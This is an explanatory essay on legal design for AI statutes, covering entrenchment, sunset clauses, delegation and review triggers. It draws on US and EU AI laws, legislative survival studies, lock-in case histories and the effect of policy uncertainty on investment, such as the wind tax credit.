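# How Hard Should AI Laws Be to Change? Entrenchment Clauses, Sunset Provisions, Delegation and Review Triggers in Technology Statutes

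## What makes a law hard or easy to change

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In most countries a statute has no end date and stays in force until the legislature passes another statute that amends it (changes part of its text) or repeals it (removes it). Both statutes usually need only a simple majority, meaning more than half of the votes cast. Legislatures sometimes instead pass a law that only a two-thirds vote can amend, one that ends on a fixed date, or one that lets a government agency rewrite the details without a new vote. These choices matter a good deal for laws on fast-moving technology such as artificial intelligence (AI), because drafters must decide how hard the text will be to change before they know how well it will suit later technology.

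### Amendment, repeal and the usual default

The US Congress repeals a law by the same steps it uses to make one. A member introduces a bill, a committee considers it and may rewrite it, the House and the Senate pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. US states do much the same, with a governor in the president's place. In the European Union (EU), the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, both have to agree to it. The Council needs more than a bare majority of governments to pass either a new law or an amendment.

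Statutes stay in force by default mostly for practical reasons. A legislature that had to vote again on everything its predecessors had passed would have little time for anything else, and nobody could sign a long contract with much confidence. The rule that a simple majority can repeal a statute rests on the idea that the members who sit in 2030 have the same authority as those who sat in 2026, so the earlier group has no obvious right to bind the later one. In Congress this idea is close to a rule of law. Vermeule's *Superstatutes* describes a standard view that one Congress cannot require a supermajority (some share larger than half, such as two-thirds) for a later Congress to repeal a law. Some US states leave more room for such requirements, especially where voters can pass statutes by ballot measure.

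### Formal and practical entrenchment

Entrenchment is anything that makes a law harder to change than an ordinary law passed by a simple majority. It can be formal or practical, and people who argue about whether a law is "permanent" often have different forms in mind. Formal entrenchment is written into the law. The US Constitution is the clearest example, since Article V requires large supermajorities for any amendment. Practical entrenchment comes from politics rather than from any clause in the law.

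Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, makes this distinction in a review of *A Republic of Statutes*. In that book, William Eskridge and John Ferejohn argue that certain American "superstatutes", including the Voting Rights Act and the Endangered Species Act, have in effect joined the constitution. Vermeule replies that none of these laws has any formal protection. Congress could repeal the Voting Rights Act with the same procedure and majorities it needed to pass it, so any difficulty in repealing it is practical.

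Some of that difficulty lies in the lawmaking process. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), a *Yale Law Journal* essay on the same book, calls the points where opponents can stop a bill "vetogates". The Constitution creates several, and the Senate adds the filibuster, under which most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. Most bills die soon after a member introduces them. Vetogates protect existing law, but they also hold back new law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

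Some laws also last because they create groups that defend them. Vermeule borrows an example from the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, the US tax deduction for mortgage interest, which gave a large group of homeowners a reason to block its repeal. Other laws last because they coordinate people. Drivers may once have disagreed about which side of the road to use, but once a country has picked a side, hardly anyone gains from reopening the question. State AI laws may be starting to work the same way. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), judges that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are now alike enough to form a de facto national standard. A company that has built its compliance work around that standard could come to prefer keeping it over reopening the debate, even if the company lobbied against the first version. Sometimes a law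 survives even though a majority wants to repeal it, because each member of that majority wrongly assumes that the others like the law.

A law's age is weak evidence of how hard it is to change. Statutes against murder are older than the Voting Rights Act and will probably outlast it, but only because almost everyone wants them. Vermeule's test is whether a law survives when a current majority opposes it. Until that happens, observers can't tell whether a law has lasted because it is popular or because it is protected, and most AI statutes are too new to have been tested this way.

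*Superstatutory Entrenchment* attributes the resilience of most US environmental statutes from around 1970 to their moderation and to agencies' skill in managing conflicts and trade-offs. The National Environmental Policy Act, for example, makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before going ahead, but does not require any particular level of protection. It has lasted even though partisan argument over it never stopped. This explanation is an interpretation of a handful of famous laws, with no comparison group of ambitious ones that failed. Still, the state AI laws resemble the Act, since they mostly require developers to write down their safety procedures and publish them.

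### Four tools

A supermajority amendment clause requires more than a simple majority of the legislature to amend a law. California voters passed the Political Reform Act of 1974, a campaign finance and lobbying law, by ballot measure. The legislature can amend it only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and only to further the act's purposes. The second requirement, a purpose condition, limits what an amendment can do regardless of how many members vote for it.

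A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature reauthorises (renews) it first. Utah put one on its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which among other things requires businesses in licensed professions to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the act was originally due to end on 7 May 2025, and the legislature extended it by two years. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) now gives the end date as 1 July 2027.

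Delegated rulemaking is power that a statute gives to an agency or the executive to write or update binding rules. New York's law on frontier models (the most capable AI models) gives this power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A legislature can also let an agency change a rule in only one direction. Under such a one-way delegation, an agency might be able to raise a coverage threshold, the number that decides which models or firms a law covers, but not lower it.

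A review trigger is a date, event or measurement that obliges someone to reconsider a rule. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) uses a date, requiring the state's AI office to send a legislative committee a report with recommended legislation before 30 November each year. That section does not require the committee to do anything with the report. The default consequence is what happens when a required review or renewal does not take place. If the drafter doesn't specify one, the rule usually stays as it was.

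Legislatures can combine these tools. Utah's short act has an end date, an annual report and an office that can make rules, and lacks only a supermajority clause.

### Lock-in and regulatory instability

Lock-in means that a rule stays in force after the facts that justified it have changed. For example, many US frontier AI bills cover developers based partly on how much computation went into training a model, according to the comparison of state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If engineers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, and that puts it below the threshold, the law won't cover it until somebody changes the number.

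The opposite problem is regulatory instability, where rules change so often or so unpredictably that people cannot plan around them. Companies preparing for Colorado's 2024 AI law experienced some of this when the state replaced the law weeks before its start date, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

A clause that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. For the computation threshold, a two-thirds clause stops a narrow new majority from repealing it after an election, but also makes the number harder to correct once it is wrong. A sunset clause makes the legislature reconsider the number, but leaves affected companies unsure which rules will apply after the expiry date. An agency can change the number within months, but can also reverse the change under a new governor. Review triggers seem less risky, but companies may delay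 spending if each review reopens the whole law.

A law can sometimes gain flexibility without losing as much durability. Eskridge and Ferejohn argue that a law's principles can last because agencies keep its details up to date. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* accepts that agencies do this but objects that updating a law is in tension with entrenching it, and that the line between adapting a law and undoing it is blurry. For example, when an agency exempts one class of AI models after another, it may be hard to tell whether it is keeping the statute sensible or removing most of its effect.

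Not every change adds to instability. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and the revision brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The change was hurried and came before the law took effect, but it probably made planning easier for companies that operate in both states.

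### The AI laws and bills, as of December 2026

According to CSIS, four duties recur across the main American frontier laws and their foreign counterparts: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks, and taking steps to reduce them. More demanding proposals have done badly. California's governor vetoed one, SB 1047, in September 2024, a year before signing the lighter SB 53. Colorado's and Utah's laws cover the use of AI on consumers rather than frontier models.

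- Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024. It is in force, with repeal due on 1 July 2027.
- Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) became law in May 2024 and never took effect.
- The EU AI Act became law in June 2024. It is in force, and its duties start in stages.
- California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
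- Colorado's replacement law (SB 26-189) got the governor's signature on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.
- Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits wait until 2028.

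Congress could alter the position of all the state laws at once, through pre-emption: a higher government's law displaces the laws of lower governments on the same subject. Federal drafts have moved away from this during 2026. The first on the list below would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, could describe three serious frontier bills, none of which would displace stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Congress has enacted none of these:

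- The Great American AI Act came out as a discussion draft in early June 2026.
- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began in the House on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties, as the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026).
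- The SAFE AI Act appeared as an outline on 19 November 2026 and as a discussion draft about two weeks later.
- The MONITOR Act is a Senate bill that Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

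## Estimating how long a law will stand if no special clause is written

Before deciding whether to add a special clause, a drafter should estimate how long the law would last without one. This means estimating separately the chance that the legislature will reopen the law at all and the chance that it will do so once the facts behind a rule have changed. Political scientists have measured the first chance for several thousand laws and programmes. The evidence on the second is mostly case histories, which tend to be about laws that went wrong.

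### Counting the votes a change would need

Each stage an amendment must pass, from the House vote to the president's signature, is a veto point, meaning that opponents who control it can keep the law as it is. For a few plausible future memberships, the drafter can ask whether opponents of change would control at least one stage. In Congress they usually would. The president's party has lacked a majority in at least one chamber for most of the time since the 1950s, and even a party that controls the presidency and both chambers seldom has the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster.

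The 60-vote practice has an exception called budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of senators change taxes and spending. Congress used it in December 2017 to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. That penalty was a central part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and the Senate had narrowly failed to repeal much more of the act a few months earlier. Senate rules keep purely regulatory provisions out of reconciliation bills, so a fee or a subsidy in an AI law would have less protection than a duty to publish a safety framework.

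Most state legislatures have nothing like the filibuster, and one party often controls both chambers and the governor's office. Colorado replaced its AI law within two years, which would have been very hard to do in Congress. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually amend any law it wants to. Changing a law in the EU is harder, as it is in Congress, because only the Commission can formally propose an amendment. A rule can therefore remain in force even when most members of the Parliament want it repealed.

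### Who would defend the rule

Procedure determines how many people could block a change to a law, but whether they would try depends on who gains from it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the example of Social Security, the US public pension, which has no legal barrier against repeal. It has lasted because it gave millions of people a reason to defend it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs also imagine a coalition that wants its climate rules to outlast its time in power. It could create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would have a stake in keeping the system, or give wide powers to an agency that shares its aims.

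A drafter can do this exercise clause by clause. Illinois's audit requirement will create paid work for auditors from 2028, giving them a reason to oppose repeal. The people a safety duty protects are spread across the population and may never learn that it helped them, so they are likely to defend it less strongly. Large developers that have already paid to comply could defend it more strongly, especially if newer rivals have not.

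A law's defenders take time to appear. Scheffler (2024) studied the parts of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back, some before they took effect. Congress repealed a long-term care insurance scheme in January 2013, before anybody had enrolled, and a tax on expensive employer health plans in December 2019, after postponing it twice. The parts that were giving people insurance did much better. Scheffler blames some of the losses on "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", and a late start date looks like a good example of one. It makes a bill easier to pass, but it also leaves years in which companies expect the costs and nobody has yet received a benefit.

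### What the survival studies found

Several studies track laws roughly as epidemiologists track patients. The researchers note when each law began, follow it year by year, and record when the legislature amends or ends it. They use these records to estimate the hazard, which is the chance that the legislature will amend or end a law in a given period if it has not already done so.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) estimates how long federal domestic programmes last, using every one that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised its main result in a Niskanen Center interview. In its first ten years a programme had a 4 to 5% chance each year of ending or changing form, and afterwards about 1%. At those rates, 60 to 66% of programmes would be intact after ten years and 54 to 60% after twenty. Government programmes are therefore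 less permanent than is popularly believed, but one that lasts ten years has a good chance of lasting thirty.

Berry and colleagues also found that changes in the governing parties' ideology mattered more than the size of the government's majority. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) collected major congressional repeals over a much longer period, from 1877 to 2012, and found that repeals spike when a united majority party comes to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*, they also found fewer repeals when the House and Senate were further apart in their views.

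Studies disagree about how durable laws passed under divided government are, which matters to anyone deciding how much to concede for a bipartisan deal. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined when Congress amends significant laws and found that those passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. In a later project report to the National Science Foundation, Maltzman and Shipan again found that laws passed under divided government were amended sooner. Ragusa's 2010 study of repeal found the reverse, at least over a long enough period.

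The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. An amendment can strengthen or repair a law, while a repeal takes something out. Timing also seems to matter. Brenner and Fazekas, reviewing this literature, conclude that laws passed by a unified government are safer for the first few years and more exposed after that. A bipartisan compromise may need early repairs because it left the hard questions vague, then last well because it contains something each party wants. That would fit all of these results, although none of the studies tested it directly.

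Ragusa used his study to make a forecast. He took political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark US laws from 1951 to 2006, traced each one in a legal database, and recorded when Congress formally repealed any provision. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, written before the 2010 midterm elections, he explained that the hazard of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls for the rest of a law's life. The hazard was about 25% lower under divided government after enactment, and about 20% lower when the enacting party kept a majority in at least one chamber. He estimated a 52% chance that some part of the Affordable Care Act would be repealed in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House, and a 69% chance in the Congress after that if they won everything in 2012.

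Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule that Ragusa had named as a likely target. He acknowledged that this was a low bar, since losing one of an estimated 1,300 provisions counted as a repeal. His figures describe the chance that a law loses some part of itself, and long laws have more parts to lose.

*Can impact assessments tame legislative drift* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) provides the best evidence from outside the US. It covers more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK passed between 2006 and 2012, and records every modification up to the end of 2012. The risk of a first change was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. British laws faced more than twice the monthly risk of the others, as one would expect in a system with few veto points, although the other three countries also have parliamentary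 governments. Each extra thousand words was associated with about a 0.8% higher risk, so a law 10,000 words longer than another would face a risk about 8% higher.

Brenner and Fazekas mainly studied impact assessments, the formal analyses of costs and benefits that governments sometimes publish with a bill. Laws with an assessment had a 32 to 42% lower rate of first modification. Brenner and Fazekas don't claim that the assessment caused this, and a ministry that writes one may have prepared the whole bill more carefully.

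When the risk peaks depends on what researchers count. For US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, *Political Learning from Rare Events* finds that it peaks about five years after creation. The risk of amendment in Europe peaks within three years, and the risk of repeal in the US peaks at about ten. In each case the risk eventually falls. Some laws probably do harden with age, but the average risk would fall even if none did, because fragile laws are changed or repealed early and sturdier ones remain. A drafter therefore can't tell from these averages whether a particular law is fragile or sturdy.

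The studies also offer little evidence about technology laws in particular. Most of the American data covers spending programmes and landmark laws, and a programme that pays people has defenders that a reporting duty lacks. The larger problem is that the studies record whether a legislature changed a law's text, but not whether the text still suited its subject. A law left unamended for 30 years counts as a survivor whether it works well or no longer applies to anything, and an amendment that corrects an outdated number counts the same as one that removes the law's main provisions. Drafters of AI bills most want to know how quickly a rule gets fixed after circumstances change, and the only evidence on that comes from individual case histories.

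### Five lock-in histories, one of them doubtful

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 requires US investigators to get a search warrant for the content of recent stored email. Once a provider has stored a message for more than 180 days, a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant is enough if the user is notified, though investigators can delay the notice. In 1986 storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage, and people began keeping old messages. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant regardless of a message's age. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day line no longer had a principled basis. The House voted 419 to 0 to remove it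 in 2016 and passed the bill again in 2017.

The Senate passed neither version. In 2016 the bill's sponsors withdrew it from committee after other senators tried to attach a disputed expansion of the FBI's powers. The 180-day cutoff was still in the statute in 2025. It does fairly little harm now, because large providers insist on warrants and the department's practice is to get them. This is partly why it survives, since few people would gain much from another fight over it.

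The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is about digital audio tape, which reached shops in 1987 and frightened record companies because it made perfect copies. The act required makers of digital recorders to pay a royalty and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, consumers could copy music at home without fear of a lawsuit. The act defined a recorder as a machine designed or marketed mainly for copying audio, which left out the ordinary computer. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable MP3 player, and the record industry sued. The appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover the Rio, because it copied files from a hard drive that held many things besides music.

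Within seven years, music copying had moved beyond what the law covered. Sony stopped making digital tape machines in 2005. Congress has neither repealed the act nor extended it to computers, and in 2020 an appeals court was still applying the 1992 definition, this time to hard drives in car stereos.

A court ruling, more than new science, disabled the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The act let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found an unreasonable risk, and it required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" remedy. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not properly compared it with milder options. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section of the act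 until Congress changed the law.

That took until June 2016, 40 years after the original act and 25 after the ruling. Senator Frank Lautenberg had been introducing reform bills since 2005 without success. The politics seem to have shifted because the chemical companies changed their position. They had been content with a weak federal law until states started writing their own rules and the EU adopted a much stricter one. They then wanted a credible national standard that would pre-empt some of the state rules. The House passed the reform by 403 to 12. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still being imported.

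The Delaney Clause, added to US food law in 1958, bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Laboratories at the time could detect residues in parts per million. As instruments improved to parts per billion and beyond, chemists found traces of carcinogens that were undetectable in 1958. Because the law treated some pesticide residues in processed food as additives, the clause could keep a newer, safer pesticide off the market while older ones with poorer test data stayed in use. In 1988 the EPA tried to avoid this by ignoring negligible risks, but in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) an appeals court ruled that the statute's wording did not allow it.

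The ruling put many pesticide uses at risk of cancellation, which gave farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups a reason to settle. In August 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and put them under a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. No House member voted against the change. The rest of the clause stayed in force, though people often give 1996 as the year it ended. The Food and Drug Administration relied on the colour-additive version in January 2025 when it withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food.

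The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, set stricter federal standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Critics soon argued that this threshold covered regional banks whose failure would not threaten the financial system. Patashnik and Zelizer, writing after the 2012 election, judged that President Obama's re-election had made repeal impossible while he was in office. In May 2018, 16 months after he left, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply standards to banks with assets above $100 billion.

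Silicon Valley Bank had about 209 billion dollars in assets when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also criticised supervisors and said that the looser rules had hindered supervision. Defenders of the 2018 change replied that the old threshold might not have saved the bank, because the official stress tests of the period had not modelled the sharp rise in interest rates that sank it. Within days of the failure, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed restoring the 2010 rules, but Congress left the new threshold in place.

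It is hard to say which of the two thresholds was the mistake. If 50 billion was too low, correcting it took eight years, which is quick compared with the other cases, but if it was about right, the rule was too easy to change.

### Testing the cases for selection bias

These histories are famous because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the technology rules from the same years that caused no trouble. The Clean Air Act's air-quality standards, which the EPA must review every five years, seldom appear on lists of frozen rules. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik warns that people misjudge durability because they notice Social Security and the interstate highways and forget the programmes that quietly ended. Judgments about lock-in have a similar bias, except that people remember the rules that aged badly.

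One partial check is to compare provisions within the same statute, since they were passed on the same date and under the same politics. The 1976 chemicals law also banned the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial compounds, by name, and that ban has stood for 50 years with little complaint. The 1986 email law's warrant requirement for new messages also aged well, though the same law contained the 180-day line. Specific wording can't be the whole problem, because the PCB ban is extremely specific. The toxicity of PCBs has stayed the same, while the price of storage, the design of music recorders and the sensitivity of laboratory instruments have all changed.

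A drafter with a week to spare could get a better estimate from local data. They could list the numbers and definitions in every technology law the legislature passed ten or fifteen years ago, then count how many have gone out of date and how many of those the legislature has corrected. This would give a rate, which five anecdotes can't, and it would include the laws that worked without attracting attention.

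### Signs that a draft is likely to lock in

With that caution about the sample, the cases still point to some features to look for in a draft:

- The text fixes a number, a device or a method of measurement that depends on current engineering, and only the legislature can change it.
- The wording is strict enough that a court would stop an agency from adapting it. This happened with both the Delaney Clause and the asbestos ban.
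- Nobody loses much when the rule goes stale. The tape law still stands partly because it stopped mattering, and large providers' insistence on warrants took the pressure off the email rule.
- A correction would have to travel with something more contentious. A bill that changes a computation threshold may also be the obvious vehicle for a fight over pre-emption.
- The companies that the rule suits are few and well organised, and the people it fails are not.
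- The law needs many veto points to agree before it can change, and it passed at an unusual moment that is unlikely to come back.

Suppose a federal bill sets a computation threshold that its drafters expect to be wrong after three years. At the 4 to 5% a year that Berry and colleagues found for young programmes, the chance that Congress reopens the law in the following five years is roughly one in five. The estimate should be higher if a court ruling or a visible failure would make the error expensive for organised groups, as *Les v. Reilly* did for pesticide makers. It should also be higher for a state with one-party control. It should be lower if the companies covered by the wrong number are happy with it.

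## Estimating the cost of rules that keep changing

A one-in-five chance that Congress reopens a computation threshold within five years may seem low to a drafter who expects the number to go stale, but high to a company that has to invest based on that threshold. Much of the cost of changing a law comes from choices people make before the change, such as delaying a project or building something that suits only the current rule. Economists have a simple model of these choices, which they have tested mostly on American power plants and wind farms.

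### Why uncertainty delays investment

Suppose a software company could spend $10 million now on a testing product that helps AI developers comply with a new rule. The product will be worth $16 million if the rule lasts and nothing if the legislature repeals it. A vote is due next year, and the company thinks the rule has a 70% chance of surviving.

If the company invests now, the product is worth 0.7 × $16 million = $11.2 million on average, which leaves $1.2 million after the $10 million cost. If it waits for the vote, it will invest only if the rule survives, so it has a 70% chance of making $6 million. That is worth $4.2 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. The company therefore does better by waiting unless the delay would cost it more than $3 million.

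That $3 million is the $10 million outlay multiplied by the 30% chance of losing it. If p is the chance that the rule survives, V is the product's value and I is the outlay, investing now is worth pV − I and waiting is worth p(V − I), so waiting is worth (1 − p)I more. At a 95% chance of survival, that advantage shrinks to $0.5 million, which a few months of lost sales could easily outweigh.

The calculation depends on the money being unrecoverable. If the company could reuse $6 million worth of the code and staff training after a repeal, it would risk only $4 million, and the advantage of waiting would fall from $3 million to $1.2 million. The calculation also depends on the vote settling whether the law stays. A company that expects another repeal attempt every year learns much less by waiting for the next vote.

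A 70% chance that the rule survives affects the company in two ways. It lowers the product's average value from $16 million to $11.2 million, and it gives the company a reason to wait to see whether the rule lasts. If the rule were certain to last but the product were worth only $11.2 million, the company would still expect to make $1.2 million and would have no reason to wait. Measuring the cost of uncertainty requires separating these two effects, which few studies do.

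Waiting makes sense for the company and has some benefit for everyone else. In three cases out of ten, it avoids $10 million of wasted work. In the other seven, AI developers go without the product for a year longer than necessary. Waiting also leaves the rule with fewer defenders when the vote comes.

### The wind tax credit

The production tax credit for wind power is probably the best-documented American policy that repeatedly came close to expiring. Congress created it in 1992. It gave the owner of a new wind farm a credit for each kilowatt-hour generated in the farm's first ten years. The credit was 1.5 cents at first and had risen with inflation to 2.2 cents by 2012. A farm had to be running before the credit's expiry date to qualify, and its owner could then count on the full ten years.

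From 1999 to 2004 Congress let the wind energy tax credit expire three times and renewed it retroactively months later each time, according to EIA's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), a report from the US government's energy statistics agency. The credit expired again at the end of 2012, and Congress renewed it two days late. The table shows how much new wind capacity, in megawatts (MW), developers added in each expiry year and the year after.

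| Credit expired in | Added that year (MW) | Added the next year (MW) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 732 | 53 | 93% |
| 2001 | 1,696 | 410 | 76% |
| 2003 | 1,687 | 389 | 77% |
| 2012 | about 13,400 | 1,087 | 92% |

The first row comes from San Diego Earth Times' *Global survey finds wind energy's explosive expansion continuing*. The figures for 2001, 2003 and 2004 come from the trade magazine Windtech International, and the 2002 figure comes from EC&M's *Blowing It*. The last row combines a count for 2012 from Chen (2024), *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, with the 2013 figure from Wiser and Bolinger (2014), *2013 Wind Technologies Market Report*. The trade figures don't agree exactly. EC&M gives 480 MW for 2004, for example, which would still be a fall of more than 70%.

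Wiser and Bolinger also report that wind-related jobs fell from 80,700 in 2012 to 50,500 in 2013. Only one wind-equipment factory opened in 2013, while more closed or stood idle. A two-day lapse in the credit had this effect because wind farms take a long time to plan. Brown's report for Congress, *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (2012), put the lead time at 12 to 18 months, so developers who wanted to finish a farm in 2013 would have had to commit before knowing whether the credit would survive. When the credit expired again at the end of 2013, Congress did not renew it until December 2014, and then did so retroactively, as EIA's *Wind power capacity additions expected to increase in last quarter of 2014* (2014) describes. By then it was too late to prompt much new building.

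The slumps in the table have several causes. Developers hurried to finish before each deadline, so some projects that would have been completed in 2013 were completed in 2012 instead. In June 2012, Brown collected forecasts from analysts, who expected 10,000 to 12,000 MW that year. For 2013 they expected 1,000 to 2,000 MW if the credit expired and 2,000 to 4,000 MW if Congress extended it. Even with an extension, they expected a fall of at least 60%, partly because buyers had already held back orders while they waited. Gas prices, electricity demand and state renewable-energy mandates also mattered.

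### Separating uncertainty from the lost subsidy

Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, disputed the conclusion many people in the industry drew from the slumps, that wind farms would not be profitable without the credit. A working-paper version, *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, explains the argument using a negotiation between a wind developer and the utility that will buy its power for 20 years.

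Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. With the credit, the developer can sell at 3 cents. If the credit is gone for good, the price is 5 cents, and the two sides still sign as long as the power is worth that much to the utility. When renewal is uncertain, the developer's lenders assume the credit won't be renewed and won't let the developer sign below 5 cents. The utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would keep the difference if Congress renewed the credit. So they sign no contract, no matter how much the power is worth to the utility.

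Utilities and developers could fix this with a contract that sets two prices, one with the credit and one without. Utilities avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want regulators or Congress to see what they would pay without the credit. Barradale found one utility that asked each developer for two bids in early 2005, and its representative said the bids differed by exactly the value of the credit. The argument depends on utilities getting the benefit, and this is good evidence that they were, although it is only one case.

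Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind-energy conferences, and about 300 (8 to 9%) responded. Of these, 91% thought at least some new projects would go ahead if the credit ended permanently, and on average they expected about a third as many as with the credit. If they were right, losing the credit permanently would have cut construction by about two-thirds, less than any of the falls in the table. The rest of each fall would come from uncertainty and from projects that developers had rushed forward. The survey answers also imply that the credit itself mattered a great deal, so Barradale's statement that the volatility was "unrelated to the underlying economics of wind" goes too far.

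Chen, an economist at Stanford, tried to separate the effects with a statistical model of when developers choose to build. Developers knew the credit was secure between 2015 and 2019, so Chen used those years to estimate how they behave when they aren't worried about renewal. Chen then attributed unusual bunching in earlier years to doubts about renewal, and estimated that developers deciding in 2011 acted as if the credit had only about a 30% chance of being renewed.

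Chen estimates that without uncertainty about renewal, developers would have started 53% fewer projects in 2011 and about 24% more in each year from 2012 to 2018. The total would have been about the same, but the later projects would have used better turbines. Farms built from 2008 to 2013 averaged 32% of their maximum output, and those built from 2014 to 2018 averaged 41%. Turbine prices also fell from a peak of about $1,700 per kilowatt to less than $1,000 after 2015. Chen estimates the total gain to society from removing the uncertainty at $5.9 billion, or 29%.

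In this case, the uncertainty made companies invest too early. A developer that misses a subsidy deadline might lose ten years of credits, so it has a strong reason to hurry, whereas the software example gave a reason to wait. An uncertain duty is more like the software example, because a company that waits can spend the money later if it has to.

Chen then asked what would happen if developers learned Congress's decision before they had to commit, but the odds of renewal stayed low. This recovered only 14% of the loss, and the other 86% came from the low odds themselves. Drafters can help a little by scheduling the renewal vote early, which is easy, but most of the damage comes from companies believing that the policy will probably end. The split depends on Chen's assumptions, particularly that developers would treat any lapse as permanent, so the exact percentages are less reliable than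 the finding that low odds did more damage than late decisions.

A long commitment in the statute doesn't necessarily solve this. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was supposed to keep wind and solar credits available until 2032, but in 2025 Congress used budget reconciliation to end them early. New projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies*, 2026). Developers reacted much as they had in 2012. Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026) reports that turbine orders from April to June were the highest in three years, although electricity demand from AI data centres also contributed.

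### Comparing firms that faced more and less uncertainty

Uncertainty about a rule usually affects a whole industry at once, so researchers have no comparison group. A lawsuit over air pollution provided an exception. In 2005 the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would require coal plants in 28 eastern states to surrender two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide, starting in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the EPA should not have included them. Until the court ruled in December 2008, plants in those three states did not know whether the rule would apply to them, while plants in the other states had much less reason to doubt it.

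Dorsey's *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) compares the two groups before and after the EPA's announcement. Plants in the three states reduced their pollution by 13% less on average, and the uncertainty delayed efficient investments, which raised compliance costs by $124 million. A plant can cut sulphur by installing a scrubber, which is expensive to build but cheap to run, or by buying cleaner coal, which takes little up-front money and is easy to stop. Plants in the three states installed fewer scrubbers. The court then ruled that Minnesota was exempt but Florida and Texas were not, and many of the plants that had held back went on to install scrubbers.

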